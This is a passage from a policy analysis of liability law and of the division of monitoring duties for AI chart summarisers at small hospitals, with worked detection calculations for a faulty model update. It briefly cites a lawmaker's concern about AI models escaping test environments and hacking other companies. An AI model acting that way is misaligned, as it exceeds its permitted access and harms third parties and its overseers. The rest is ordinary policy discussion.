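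Such a rule should depend on something a hospital cannot easily change, like its number of admissions. If it depended on whether a hospital had an analyst, the hospital could lower its liability by dismissing the analyst.

### The SAFE AI Act and other bills on developers

The newest proposal, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. It would also put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the commerce secretary block dangerous models. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the bill on 19 November 2026 and the draft text on 2 December (Targeted News Service). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as the strongest of three frontier AI bills now before Congress.

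A patient is a third party in the ordinary sense, because she neither built the model nor used it. It is much less clear that leaving a drug out of a summary is an action against her. That phrase better describes an AI agent breaking into another company's computers. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complained about models that escape their test environments and hack other companies. A clinical agent that cancelled a prescription by mistake would be a stronger case than a summariser, since the model itself would have acted.

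The bill concerns frontier models, so even if its liability rule covered a summary, the patient would have a claim against the company that trained the model but probably not against the vendor that wrote the prompt. Most of the bill's measures would also take effect only after 18 months.

Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act has a similar limit. It would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents cause harm (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A bill from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy would make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*), so it would not cover a summary.

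Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act comes closer to addressing the gap. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes a duty of care for both developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm. Harm from an omitted drug is foreseeable, so a patient could probably rely on that duty. But the bill would add a federal duty to a small hospital's existing one without making the hospital better able to meet either.

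| Bill | Main sponsors | Last known stage |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Durbin and Hawley | Introduced September 2025; in the Senate Judiciary Committee |
| RISE Act | Senator Cynthia Lummis | Introduced June 2025; in the Senate Commerce Committee |
| SAFE AI Act | Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer | Discussion draft, December 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Trahan | Discussion draft, October 2026 |
| Bill on hacking by AI agents | Hawley and Murphy | Introduced by October 2026 |
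| Trump America AI Act | Blackburn | Discussion draft, March 2026 |

Trackers still list the two older bills at their first stages (PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* and PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview*). Any bill this Congress has not passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce their bills in the next Congress.

### Protecting developers that disclose

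Some reformers would reduce liability in return for good conduct. *The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (2025), from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes a "carrot" in which a company gets immunity if it accepts measures such as outside audits and public disclosure. The company can then be open about its practices without supplying evidence to people who might sue it.

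Lummis's bill is the clearest example. Under the U.S. Senate's *RISE Act of 2025* (2025), a developer would be immune from civil liability for its product's errors when a licensed professional used the product to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to:

1. publish a model card covering the training data, the tests, the results and the product's limitations
2. publish the instructions that shape the model's behaviour, including the system prompt, with redactions only for trade secrets unrelated to safety
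3. clearly tell professionals about the product's known limitations, the ways it fails and its appropriate uses
4. update this information within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering an important new kind of failure

*Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*, from Sen. Lummis' office, argues that developers now face legal risk even when trained professionals use their tools responsibly, and that differing state rules discourage investment.

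The disclosure would be useful because the federal duty to provide model cards ends on 28 December, and this bill would give vendors a strong reason to keep publishing them. It would also go further than the federal duty by covering frontier developers and requiring publication of the prompt. With the prompt published, an outside researcher could have seen, without running a trial, that Epic's summariser gave emergency and primary care physicians the same instructions.

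But in the missing warfarin case, the bill would mainly block the patient's claim. Its definition of an error includes a material omission that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm. "Developer" includes a company that sells another firm's technology under its own brand, so both the vendor and the frontier developer could qualify for immunity. The physician and the hospital would get none. A patient harmed by a vendor's bad prompt could therefore be left with claims against only the physician and the hospital, who had no control over the prompt.

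The hospital might also lose its own claim against the vendor, since the immunity covers civil liability in general. State claims for fraud or knowing misrepresentation would survive, and a developer that acted recklessly would not be immune.

Supporters could reply that a professional who knows a tool's limits can decide how far to trust it. That is a fair point about faults the professional can see, but a physician cannot tell from a general warning about omissions which summaries have them.

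The conditions also reward disclosure more than testing. A vendor could qualify by accurately describing a weak test, provided its card was as rigorous as those of its peers. If every vendor tested badly, that standard would be low. The duty to report a new failure begins when the developer discovers it, so a vendor that never monitored its product would have less to report. The exception for recklessness might apply to a vendor that deliberately avoided looking for failures, but proving this would be hard.

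The 30-day allowance also matters because a vendor could keep its immunity after a faulty update while the published card still described the old version. In the invented example, the 1,000 hospitals would produce about 82,000 summaries in 30 days, with about 164 dangerous errors at the usual rate, and a faulty update could raise that number.

Congress could fix these weaknesses. It could require continuing tests on patients from different kinds of hospital, a minimum result, and publication of the results before an update takes effect. It could also limit the immunity to claims the hospital or its insurer could pay. Vendors would then find the bargain less attractive, and some might prefer to risk being sued.

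### Protecting hospitals that use an accredited tester

A safe harbour could instead protect the hospital. A hospital would not be negligent for failing to validate a product itself if an accredited body had tested that version on comparable patients and the hospital used it as tested. The hospital would still have to check its own workflow and report suspected errors. A patient could sue the vendor for a faulty product, or the physician for careless treatment.

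Such a rule suits a small hospital well because it sets conditions the hospital can meet, in place of a test it cannot run. It would also create the demand for testing that the proposed US assurance laboratories lacked. Each hospital would pay only a share of the cost, since one accredited test could serve every hospital with similar patients.

No national body offers such tests for chart summarisers. A law that recognised certificates before anyone could test the products properly would encourage weak ones. Vendors who were free to choose their tester would also look for the most lenient. A public body could address both problems by setting the pass mark, assigning testers to products and withdrawing protection when the vendor changed the model.

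Full immunity would also be too generous. A hospital that ignored three complaints about missing medicines because the product had a certificate should not escape liability. A rebuttable presumption would work better. The court would assume that the hospital had chosen and checked the tool reasonably unless the patient showed otherwise. A small hospital would have less certainty than under full immunity, but it would have to keep watching for problems.

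### Limiting what contracts can shift

The contract between the hospital and vendor can undo almost any of these rules. In the previous example, a $20,000 cap left the hospital to pay 99% of a $2 million payment. The AI LEAD Act would forbid developers from using contracts with deployers to waive rights or "unreasonably" limit liability for harm caused by the product, and a court could refuse to enforce such terms. That would help a 25-bed hospital more than any advice to negotiate, because the hospital would not need bargaining power.

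The bill does not define an unreasonable limit. A cap of 1% of the loss looks unreasonable, but courts might disagree about a cap of 50%, and a small hospital could not easily afford to litigate the question. A statutory minimum cap would be clearer.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, proposes stricter rules in a model bill. The bill would void business contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability onto others. The developer would count as the manufacturer unless somebody altered the AI model substantially and unforeseeably. A vendor's ordinary prompt is foreseeable, so it would not by itself release the developer. Developers, distributors and deployers could all be liable to the patient, with each one's share based on its contribution to the harm.

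This protection stops frontier developers from shifting their liability to vendors, but vendors may still be able to shift theirs to hospitals. For chart summaries, the vendor's contract is usually the one that matters. A small hospital would also need evidence of what each party contributed, so the law would do more if it required vendors to keep the model version, input and output long enough to investigate.

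Vendors might raise their prices if they could no longer cap their losses. But a vendor that supplies 1,000 hospitals can spread a $2 million payment across them at $2,000 each, while a small hospital might struggle to survive making that payment alone.

### Compulsory insurance

Liability is worth little if the liable company cannot pay. In 2020 the European Parliament proposed strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems, with compulsory insurance and a limit of €2 million for death or injury. Operators would have included both those who run a system and those who provide continuing technical support, so a hospital and its vendor might both have had to buy insurance. The European Commission chose a different approach in its 2022 proposal.

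Insurance could make up for some of what a small hospital lacks. An insurer covering all 1,000 hospitals would see claims from all of them, and could require vendors to supply test results before it covered their products. But if only 2% of injured patients claimed, it would see one claim every two and a half years, far too few to base its prices on past claims. It would probably rely on questionnaires about governance, which a hospital can complete without testing anything.

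Requiring vendors to carry insurance makes more sense than insuring only the hospital. A vendor's insurer could spread the cost of one good test over many customers, and an injured patient would still be compensated if a start-up failed. Compulsory insurance would also weaken the case for holding a small hospital liable in place of an insolvent developer, as the AI LEAD Act would. The requirement might keep new vendors out of the market if insurers refused to cover them, so a government might have to insure those vendors itself.

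### No-fault compensation

A no-fault fund pays injured people without requiring proof that anyone was careless. The United States has one for certain vaccine injuries, financed by a tax on each dose. New Zealand's fund covers injuries from medical treatment generally, and in return patients give up most rights to sue for compensation.

A fund for AI injuries could charge vendors for each use of their products. With the invented figures, a levy of $10 per summary would compensate every injured patient in full, not counting the cost of running the fund. The woman in the warfarin case would not have to prove whether the prompt or the model caused the drug's omission. She would only have to show that the omission led to her injury, and somebody would still have to notice it first.

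The fund would appeal to small hospitals mainly because reporting an error would no longer expose them to a ruinous claim. Staff might report more cases, and the fund could record the product and model version for each. That would improve incident detection more directly than fault-based liability does.

A flat levy would not reward a vendor for making its product safer. The fund could charge more for products with more injuries per use, but it would have to adjust for some vendors' customers reporting injuries more diligently than others. A fund limited to AI would also treat similar patients differently, because a patient whose physician missed the warfarin without using AI would still have to sue. New Zealand's broader scheme avoids this, but the United States would have to change far more than its AI law to copy it.

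### The EU's withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed to make it easier to sue over AI without removing the need to prove fault. The proposal would have let courts order companies and users of high-risk AI to disclose evidence. If a claimant proved that a defendant had broken a relevant duty, it would also have let the court presume, under certain conditions, that the breach caused the AI system's output or its failure to produce one.

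The proposal would also have applied to hospitals. A hospital that failed to monitor a high-risk system as the system's instructions required could have faced the presumption, which would have encouraged it to follow them. A small hospital would have found following the instructions easier than validating the product from scratch. But a hospital without an analyst could be unable to follow them, and the proposal offered no general exemption for such hospitals.

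The directive would probably not have covered the most common use of clinical AI. Its introduction said there was no need to cover damage caused by a human decision when the AI had only supplied information or advice. The physician who read the summary and prescribed ibuprofen made such a decision. Her patient would have had to rely on ordinary negligence law or the revised product liability directive.

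The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", and completed the withdrawal that October. Industry groups had argued that the directive would duplicate the AI Act and the new product liability rules. Some members of the European Parliament wanted to keep it because without it victims would face different rules on fault in each country. Both points have some merit, but the loss of the directive matters less for chart summaries than for AI that acts without a clinician, because of how the directive treated human decisions.

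### Which proposals require local validation?

Only Price and Cohen's rule and an accredited-tester safe harbour directly address whether a product works for a particular hospital's patients. The other changes might encourage testing for this, but only if a vendor or court concluded that reasonable care, or a lower premium, required it.

| Proposal | Would it reach the missing warfarin? | Local validation |
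|---|---|---|
| Enterprise liability for hospitals | Yes, if someone in the hospital was negligent | Direct: the rule is meant to make hospitals adapt and monitor AI |
| AI LEAD Act | Very probably, through the vendor | By inference: careless testing counts as careless design |
| Liability that grows when the buyer cannot test | Yes, for faults that need pooled data | By inference: the vendor can defend itself with tests on comparable patients |
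| SAFE AI Act | Doubtful | None apparent in the liability rule |
| RISE Act | Yes, by protecting the developer and vendor | None required: the card describes whatever tests the developer ran |
| Safe harbour for an accredited test | Yes, by protecting the hospital | Direct, if the test covers comparable patients |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Possibly, if the frontier model was defective | By inference |
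| Compulsory insurance | Only if somebody is liable | By inference, through the insurer's conditions |
| No-fault fund | Yes, if someone recognises the omission | By inference, if safer products pay less |
| EU AI Liability Directive, withdrawn | Probably not, because a physician decided | By inference, if the instructions called for it |

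## How could each task be assigned, and would failures be caught?

Changing liability law could give companies and hospitals more reason to look for faults, but it would not settle who should look for them. *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (Owens, Griffen and Damaraju, 2025) reports interviews with 21 experts who work with medical AI. Nearly all knew that models can get worse over time or fail some patients, but many were unsure whose job it was to notice. One computer scientist thought that it was not a machine-learning researcher's job and that hospital IT teams were too overwhelmed by old software to take it on. Another had worked at an institution where the laboratory system produced wrong results for six months before a researcher happened to notice.

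### Each hospital checks for itself

Researchers usually judge a medical model by testing it on data from one or a few outside sites, often chosen because the data were available. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*, argue that a good result at those sites is weak evidence of how the model will perform at the next hospital. Many models use information about how a hospital delivers care, so they would want to know how one could predict readmissions equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai. Clinicians also respond differently to the same recommendation, and only a local test can account for this. Youssef and colleagues want every site to test a model before using it and to retest it regularly.

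They were writing about predictive models, which a hospital can often retune on its own data. A hospital usually cannot retune a chart summariser, so after a bad result it can only complain to the vendor or stop using the tool. But their point about clinicians applies at least as strongly to text, which people can skim or ignore. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) also warns that certification before launch cannot replace monitoring afterwards, and that hospitals cannot simply copy each other's thresholds.

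Hospital laboratories already work somewhat like this. One expert Owens and her colleagues interviewed pointed out that US laboratories must validate even FDA-approved tests locally, and that each must appoint a director responsible for the work. It would be worth naming one responsible person for AI too. The comparison is weaker for checking accuracy, because a laboratory can test its machine on a sample with a known answer, while a chart has no single correct summary.

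Cost is the main objection. Nigam Shah of Stanford, who co-wrote the 2023 article calling for local validation, asked in Scientific American whether AI would be viable if it raised the cost of care by 20%.

### One body evaluates each product

Palmieri and colleagues doubt that thousands of hospitals should each repeat this work, and suggest treating AI more like physicians. A hospital relies on a state licensing agency rather than examining every new physician's competence from scratch. An authority could similarly evaluate AI products once, but no such agency exists, and the FDA would need a much larger budget to cover all clinical AI. Palmieri and colleagues think the expense might pay for itself by reducing duplicated work and improving performance.

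Eric Bressman and three co-authors have worked out what a licence for generative AI might involve. Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* sets out their scheme:

1. The product passes standard tests of defined skills, much as a physician passes board examinations.
2. It works under supervision at accredited health systems, in a kind of residency.
3. The licence states what the product may do, for which patients and with how much supervision.
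4. Each hospital's AI committee decides where to use the product, monitors its quality and can switch it off.
5. The product retakes updated tests every year. A digital board handles complaints, can suspend the licence and keeps a public list of disciplined models.

Alon Bergman, Zeke Emanuel and Bob Wachter have since endorsed licensing, especially for AI that carries out tasks without supervision, according to Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent–But Effects Fade*.

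The scheme would relieve small hospitals of the hardest testing, but its fourth step still makes them responsible for monitoring. The comparison with physicians also doesn't hold when a vendor updates its product, because the vendor can replace the model behind a summariser in an evening, while a physician's skills rarely change that quickly.

### The vendor pays

Michael Craige, who runs Precoh, argues in The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* that the developer that controls the model should bear the extra cost of oversight. Without a duty on the developer, each buyer has to devise its own checks for every algorithm. Craige wanted to strengthen the model-card duty, which the government has since decided to end. Under his proposal, developers would have published machine-readable cards with version numbers, so that hospitals, insurers and accreditors could check them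 continuously. A small hospital could at least use such a card to see that its model had changed.

Fang and colleagues want vendors to enable monitoring as a condition of deployment. They also say a vendor with several AI products should designate one core system to hold them all to the same standards. Their evidence comes from radiology, but the argument about who controls the product also applies to AI products that handle text.

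The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2025) told the FDA that the companies that sell AI tools should be responsible for keeping them reliable. It asked for standards that would set performance measures, thresholds for further evaluation and a duty to keep users informed. But in the same letter it asked the FDA to exempt clinical decision support and administrative tools. Most chart summarisers would probably fall into one of those groups, so the proposal would leave out a product that small hospitals are particularly badly placed to check.

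Manufacturers argue that they do not need new duties. The FDA received more than 100 comments on the subject, and MedTech Dive reports that the American College of Surgeons sided with the hospitals while device companies favoured existing rules. In RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*, the trade group MDMA points out that manufacturers must already monitor feedback, handle complaints and deal with faulty products. MDMA also suggested that "locked" models, which do not change by themselves, may not need monitoring after launch.

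Manufacturers are right to object to duplicate rules, which would waste money. But a complaints system works only if somebody notices the fault and complains, and clinicians often can't see what a summary has left out. Even a locked model changes when the vendor replaces it, and device rules don't apply to a summariser that is not a device.

### The work is shared

Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues propose that the developer track drift and the hospital monitor its own workflow. They argue that testing before release cannot be enough, because clinicians change what they ask and expect of a tool as they get used to it. The developer can detect when a new version behaves differently, while the hospital can notice changes in how staff work, for example that its night staff have stopped opening the original notes.

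Most of them work at Google, which would benefit from an arrangement that leaves workflow safety to its customers. To their credit, they also call for independent validation and a clear agreement on who does what. Without that agreement, each side may assume that the other is checking, and the physician could be the only safeguard left. One legal expert in the interviews compared this to sending a whole football team off the pitch except the goalkeeper.

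Kellogg and colleagues propose that hospitals share some of the work. Many hospitals use the same few language models, so they could keep standard logs of how they use them and look for problems together, without exchanging patient data or models. The informatics association AMIA goes further and supports sharing data between institutions for combined reporting, according to its *Washington Download* (2025). Software could keep the logs at a small hospital, but somebody would still have to judge whether the summaries were good.

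### Hospitals that cannot monitor do not deploy

Under a stricter rule, a hospital would not use a tool if it could not tell when the tool had started to fail. Patients never agreed to the risk of an undetected failure, and the hospital cannot tell them how large that risk is. The rule is also easy to understand, and some hospitals already follow it out of necessity. The AHA says many rural and safety-net hospitals have not deployed AI because they lack the staff or money to oversee it.

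*Human-centered AI in healthcare teams* warns that uniform monitoring standards could exclude the clinics that might benefit most, and so concentrate AI in well-resourced health systems. A town with two doctors may gain more than a university hospital from a tool that saves an hour of paperwork. The article would keep clinician review, transparency and attention to bias everywhere, but let poorer clinics phase in audits, use simpler documentation or share resources.

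This reply assumes that the tool helps and that the two doctors have time to review its output. If they don't have time, the most important remaining safeguard won't work in practice. Refusing the tool makes most sense when its errors could be severe and nobody else is monitoring it. If a vendor or public body monitored the tool well, a hospital's lack of an analyst would be a much weaker reason to refuse.

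### Four tests for assigning a task

Four questions help to decide who should do a particular piece of checking:

1. Who has the information needed to notice the fault?
2. Who can fix it?
3. Who can do the work most cheaply across many hospitals?
4. Who has a reason to hide the result?

For a chart summariser, the answers look roughly like this:

| Party | Information | Power to fix | Cost at scale | Reason to hide |
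|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Could see many products' traffic, but contracts limit what it may read | Can change the model | Low per summary | Strong: bad results could cost it sales |
| Product vendor | Inputs, outputs and model version, if contracts allow | Can change the prompt, the text limit and the model version | Low per summary | Strong, for the same reason |
| Small hospital | The whole chart, the patient and the working routine | Can change the routine or stop using the tool | High | Some: results could help a patient sue |
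| Outside body | Only what others send it | Can publish results or withdraw approval | Low per summary, if somebody funds it | Weak, unless vendors pay for or control it |

Hospitals also have a reason to hide faults, or at least not to look for them. Owens and colleagues describe "strategic ignorance", in which an institution can gain by not measuring harm because it may avoid blame for what it says it never knew about. Their 21 interviews can't show how common this is. But most interviewees who build or use AI could describe a model that had failed, and in nearly all of those cases someone had discovered the failure by chance or through an improvised check.

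The vendor does well on the first three questions and badly on the fourth, which is a good reason to have it do most of the counting but have someone else assess the count as well.

### A faulty update

Suppose a vendor supplies a chart summariser to 300 small hospitals that each produce 3,000 summaries a year. One summary in 2,000 has an omission that could seriously harm the patient, such as leaving out a blood-thinning drug. The vendor installs a new model, and the rate rises to one in 500. Suppose also that reviewers recognise every serious omission and never flag a good summary.

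A hospital that reads every summary expects 1.5 serious omissions a year before the update and 6 after it. The actual number will vary by chance, so the hospital needs a rule for when to act. If each summary has the same chance p of a serious omission, the chance of finding exactly k of them in n summaries is:

P(k) = [n! ÷ (k! × (n − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Adding P(0) through P(4) gives the chance of finding fewer than five in a year, which is 98% before the update and 28% after. An alarm set at five would therefore sound by mistake in about 2% of ordinary years and have about a 72% chance of sounding in the year after the update.

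The vendor can get a better answer much sooner by reviewing a random 10% of the summaries from all 300 hospitals:

| | One hospital | Vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Period | One year | 30 days |
| Summaries reviewed | 3,000 | About 7,400 |
| Expected serious omissions before the update | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| Expected serious omissions after the update | 6 | 14.8 |
| Alarm sounds at | 5 | 9 |
| Chance of a false alarm in the period | About 2% | About 1% |
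| Chance of catching the fault in the period | About 72% | About 96% |

The false-alarm rates cover different periods, which makes the vendor's look better by comparison. If the vendor ran the same check every 30 days, it would have about a 15% chance of at least one false alarm a year. Setting the alarm threshold at eleven would cut this to about 2%, the same as the hospital's, and still give an 87% chance of catching the fault in the first 30 days.

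If each summary takes ten minutes and labor costs $100 an hour, the hospital would spend 500 hours a year, at a cost of $50,000. The vendor would spend $1.5 million a year, or $5,000 per hospital.

### How each position would handle the update

A small hospital is very unlikely to have 500 hours to spare. If it read only 30 summaries after the update, it would have a 6% chance of seeing even one serious omission. But local checking can find some faults that the vendor's sample can't. Suppose the rate of serious omissions rose to one in 500 summaries at a single hospital because it had changed how it files medication notes. The vendor's expected count over 30 days would rise from 3.70 to 3.74, too small a change to distinguish from chance. The hospital would still have a 72% chance of seeing at least one omission if it read every summary, and a nurse who knew about the filing change might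 suspect the problem much sooner.

A licence based on tests of the old model would not catch the fault. With yearly retests, the new model could run untested for almost a year and produce about 1,800 serious omissions across the 300 hospitals, compared with 450 from the old one. Licensing would work much better if it required a test before every update. A licensing body that ran the new model on 7,400 stored charts would have the same 96% chance of catching the fault, before any patient was affected. The reading would cost about $123,000 per update, or $411 per hospital.

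The vendor's monitoring catches the fault only after patients have been exposed to it. In 30 days, the new model would make about 148 serious omissions across the 300 hospitals, 111 more than the old model would. The vendor could avoid most of the extra omissions by first updating only 30 hospitals and reviewing every summary there. It would read the same 7,400 summaries and have the same chance of catching the fault, but the new model would make only about 15 serious omissions in the meantime. Some of the 30 hospitals would need to be small and rural, or the vendor could miss a fault that appears mainly in such hospitals' records.

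The vendor's incentives also matter. If its reviewers classed half of the serious omissions as minor and the alarm threshold stayed at nine, the chance of an alarm in the first 30 days would fall from 96% to 32%. This could happen without anyone lying, if reviewers gave the product the benefit of the doubt in borderline cases.

Sharing the work would combine the vendor's large sample with the hospital's knowledge of its own changes. If a hospital refused to deploy the faulty model, its patients would avoid about six serious omissions a year. Whether those patients would be better off depends on what physicians miss when they read long charts unaided, which a count of AI omissions does not measure.

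### When reviewers miss omissions

The calculation so far overestimates how much reviewers catch. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the omissions planted by researchers. In another, clinicians who had the source document caught 50.4%, which the paper describes as an optimistic upper limit. The paper's own best AI judges caught 24.6% to 36.9%, though on different material.

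Reviewers also disagree about which omissions matter. *OmitEHR* (2026) tests software that lists possible omissions for a clinician to check. Two clinicians independently reviewed 250 of these from 25 AI summaries of hospital stays. At least one clinician judged 141 clinically meaningful, but both judged only 71 meaningful, and those came from 24 of the 25 summaries. A vendor that counted every "meaningful" omission would therefore flag almost every summary, so it would need a much narrower written definition of a serious omission.

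The next table shows how much these problems matter. Each alarm uses the lowest threshold that keeps the false-alarm rate at 2% or less for the period.

| What the reviewers do | Hospital's alarm | Fault caught within a year | Vendor's alarm | Fault caught within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch every serious omission | 5 | 72% | 9 | 96% |
| Catch half | 4 | 35% | 6 | 75% |
| Catch 30% | 3 | 27% | 5 | 46% |
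| Catch all, but wrongly flag 1 good summary in 1,000 | 10 | 41% | 19 | 78% |

Because real reviewers miss some omissions, a hospital that read every summary for a year would probably still miss the fault. The vendor could repeat its check each month, so even if its reviewers caught only 30% of omissions, its chance of detecting the fault would reach 84% after three months. However, the vendor needs to know roughly what share of omissions its reviewers catch so that it can set the alarm threshold to match. If they caught half and it left the threshold at nine, it would have only a 32% chance of detecting the fault in the first month.

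Software could help by reading every summary. An AI judge that caught 30% of serious omissions across all 74,000 summaries a month would find an average of 11 a month before the update and 44 after it, and that increase would be hard to miss. But if the judge also wrongly flagged 1% of good summaries, there would be about 740 false flags a month, and ordinary variation in that number could hide most of the increase.

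### A possible assignment

An outside body could check the vendor's count without repeating all the work. It could secretly plant 100 omissions among the summaries that the vendor's reviewers read. If the reviewers caught 50, their true catch rate would probably be between 40% and 60%, and the body could adjust the alarm to account for that rate. It could also re-read a sample of the omissions the vendor classed as minor.

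The hospital's share should be small enough for it to do. North Country's committee in Vermont, which Batchelder and Dale describe, already does much of it without a data scientist. Hospitals that can't manage even this could follow England's example of shared clinical safety officers. SSLMCs, which advises general practices, suggests that practices ask the regional NHS board to fund and train a GP to do the job for all of them. Several American rural hospitals could share an officer in the same way, although no public body has a duty to pay for one. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* lists missing critical information among the hazards to look for in note-writing tools.

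Someone also has to connect the individual cases. One expert interviewed imagined a nurse who notices that a tool has failed a patient from a small minority group, and another nurse who sees the same thing months later. Each would think it was a one-off. A registry that received both reports could ask the vendor to look for more cases.

The table below applies the four tests to a chart summariser at a small hospital.

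| Task | Who would do it | Why | What is in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Local validation** | | | |
| Test each new version on varied stored charts before release | Vendor, with an outside body checking the results | The vendor controls the update and can spread the cost | Whether a public licensing body should run the test, and who would fund it |
| Check about 30 summaries and the working routine before use | Hospital | It knows its own staff and notes, and the check takes about five hours | Whether this is enough without a local test of accuracy |
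| **Post-deployment monitoring** | | | |
| Count serious omissions after each update | Vendor | It can sample every customer's summaries and knows the version | Whether it may read the charts, and whether manufacturers need new duties |
| Audit the count and publish it | Outside body | It has less reason to hide a bad result | How to keep large vendors from controlling it |
| Watch for local changes and new uses | Hospital, with a shared safety officer if needed | A pooled sample would miss a fault at one site | Who pays the officer |
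| **Incident detection** | | | |
| Notice and record a harmful case | Hospital's clinicians | They see the patient and the original notes | How much checking busy clinicians can really do |
| Combine reports from many hospitals | Registry or patient safety organisation | One hospital sees too few cases to find a pattern | Whether reporting should be compulsory |
| Find the cause and repair it | Vendor, then the frontier developer if the model is at fault | They control the prompt and the model | How long to keep the text needed to investigate, and who pays if the cause stays unclear |
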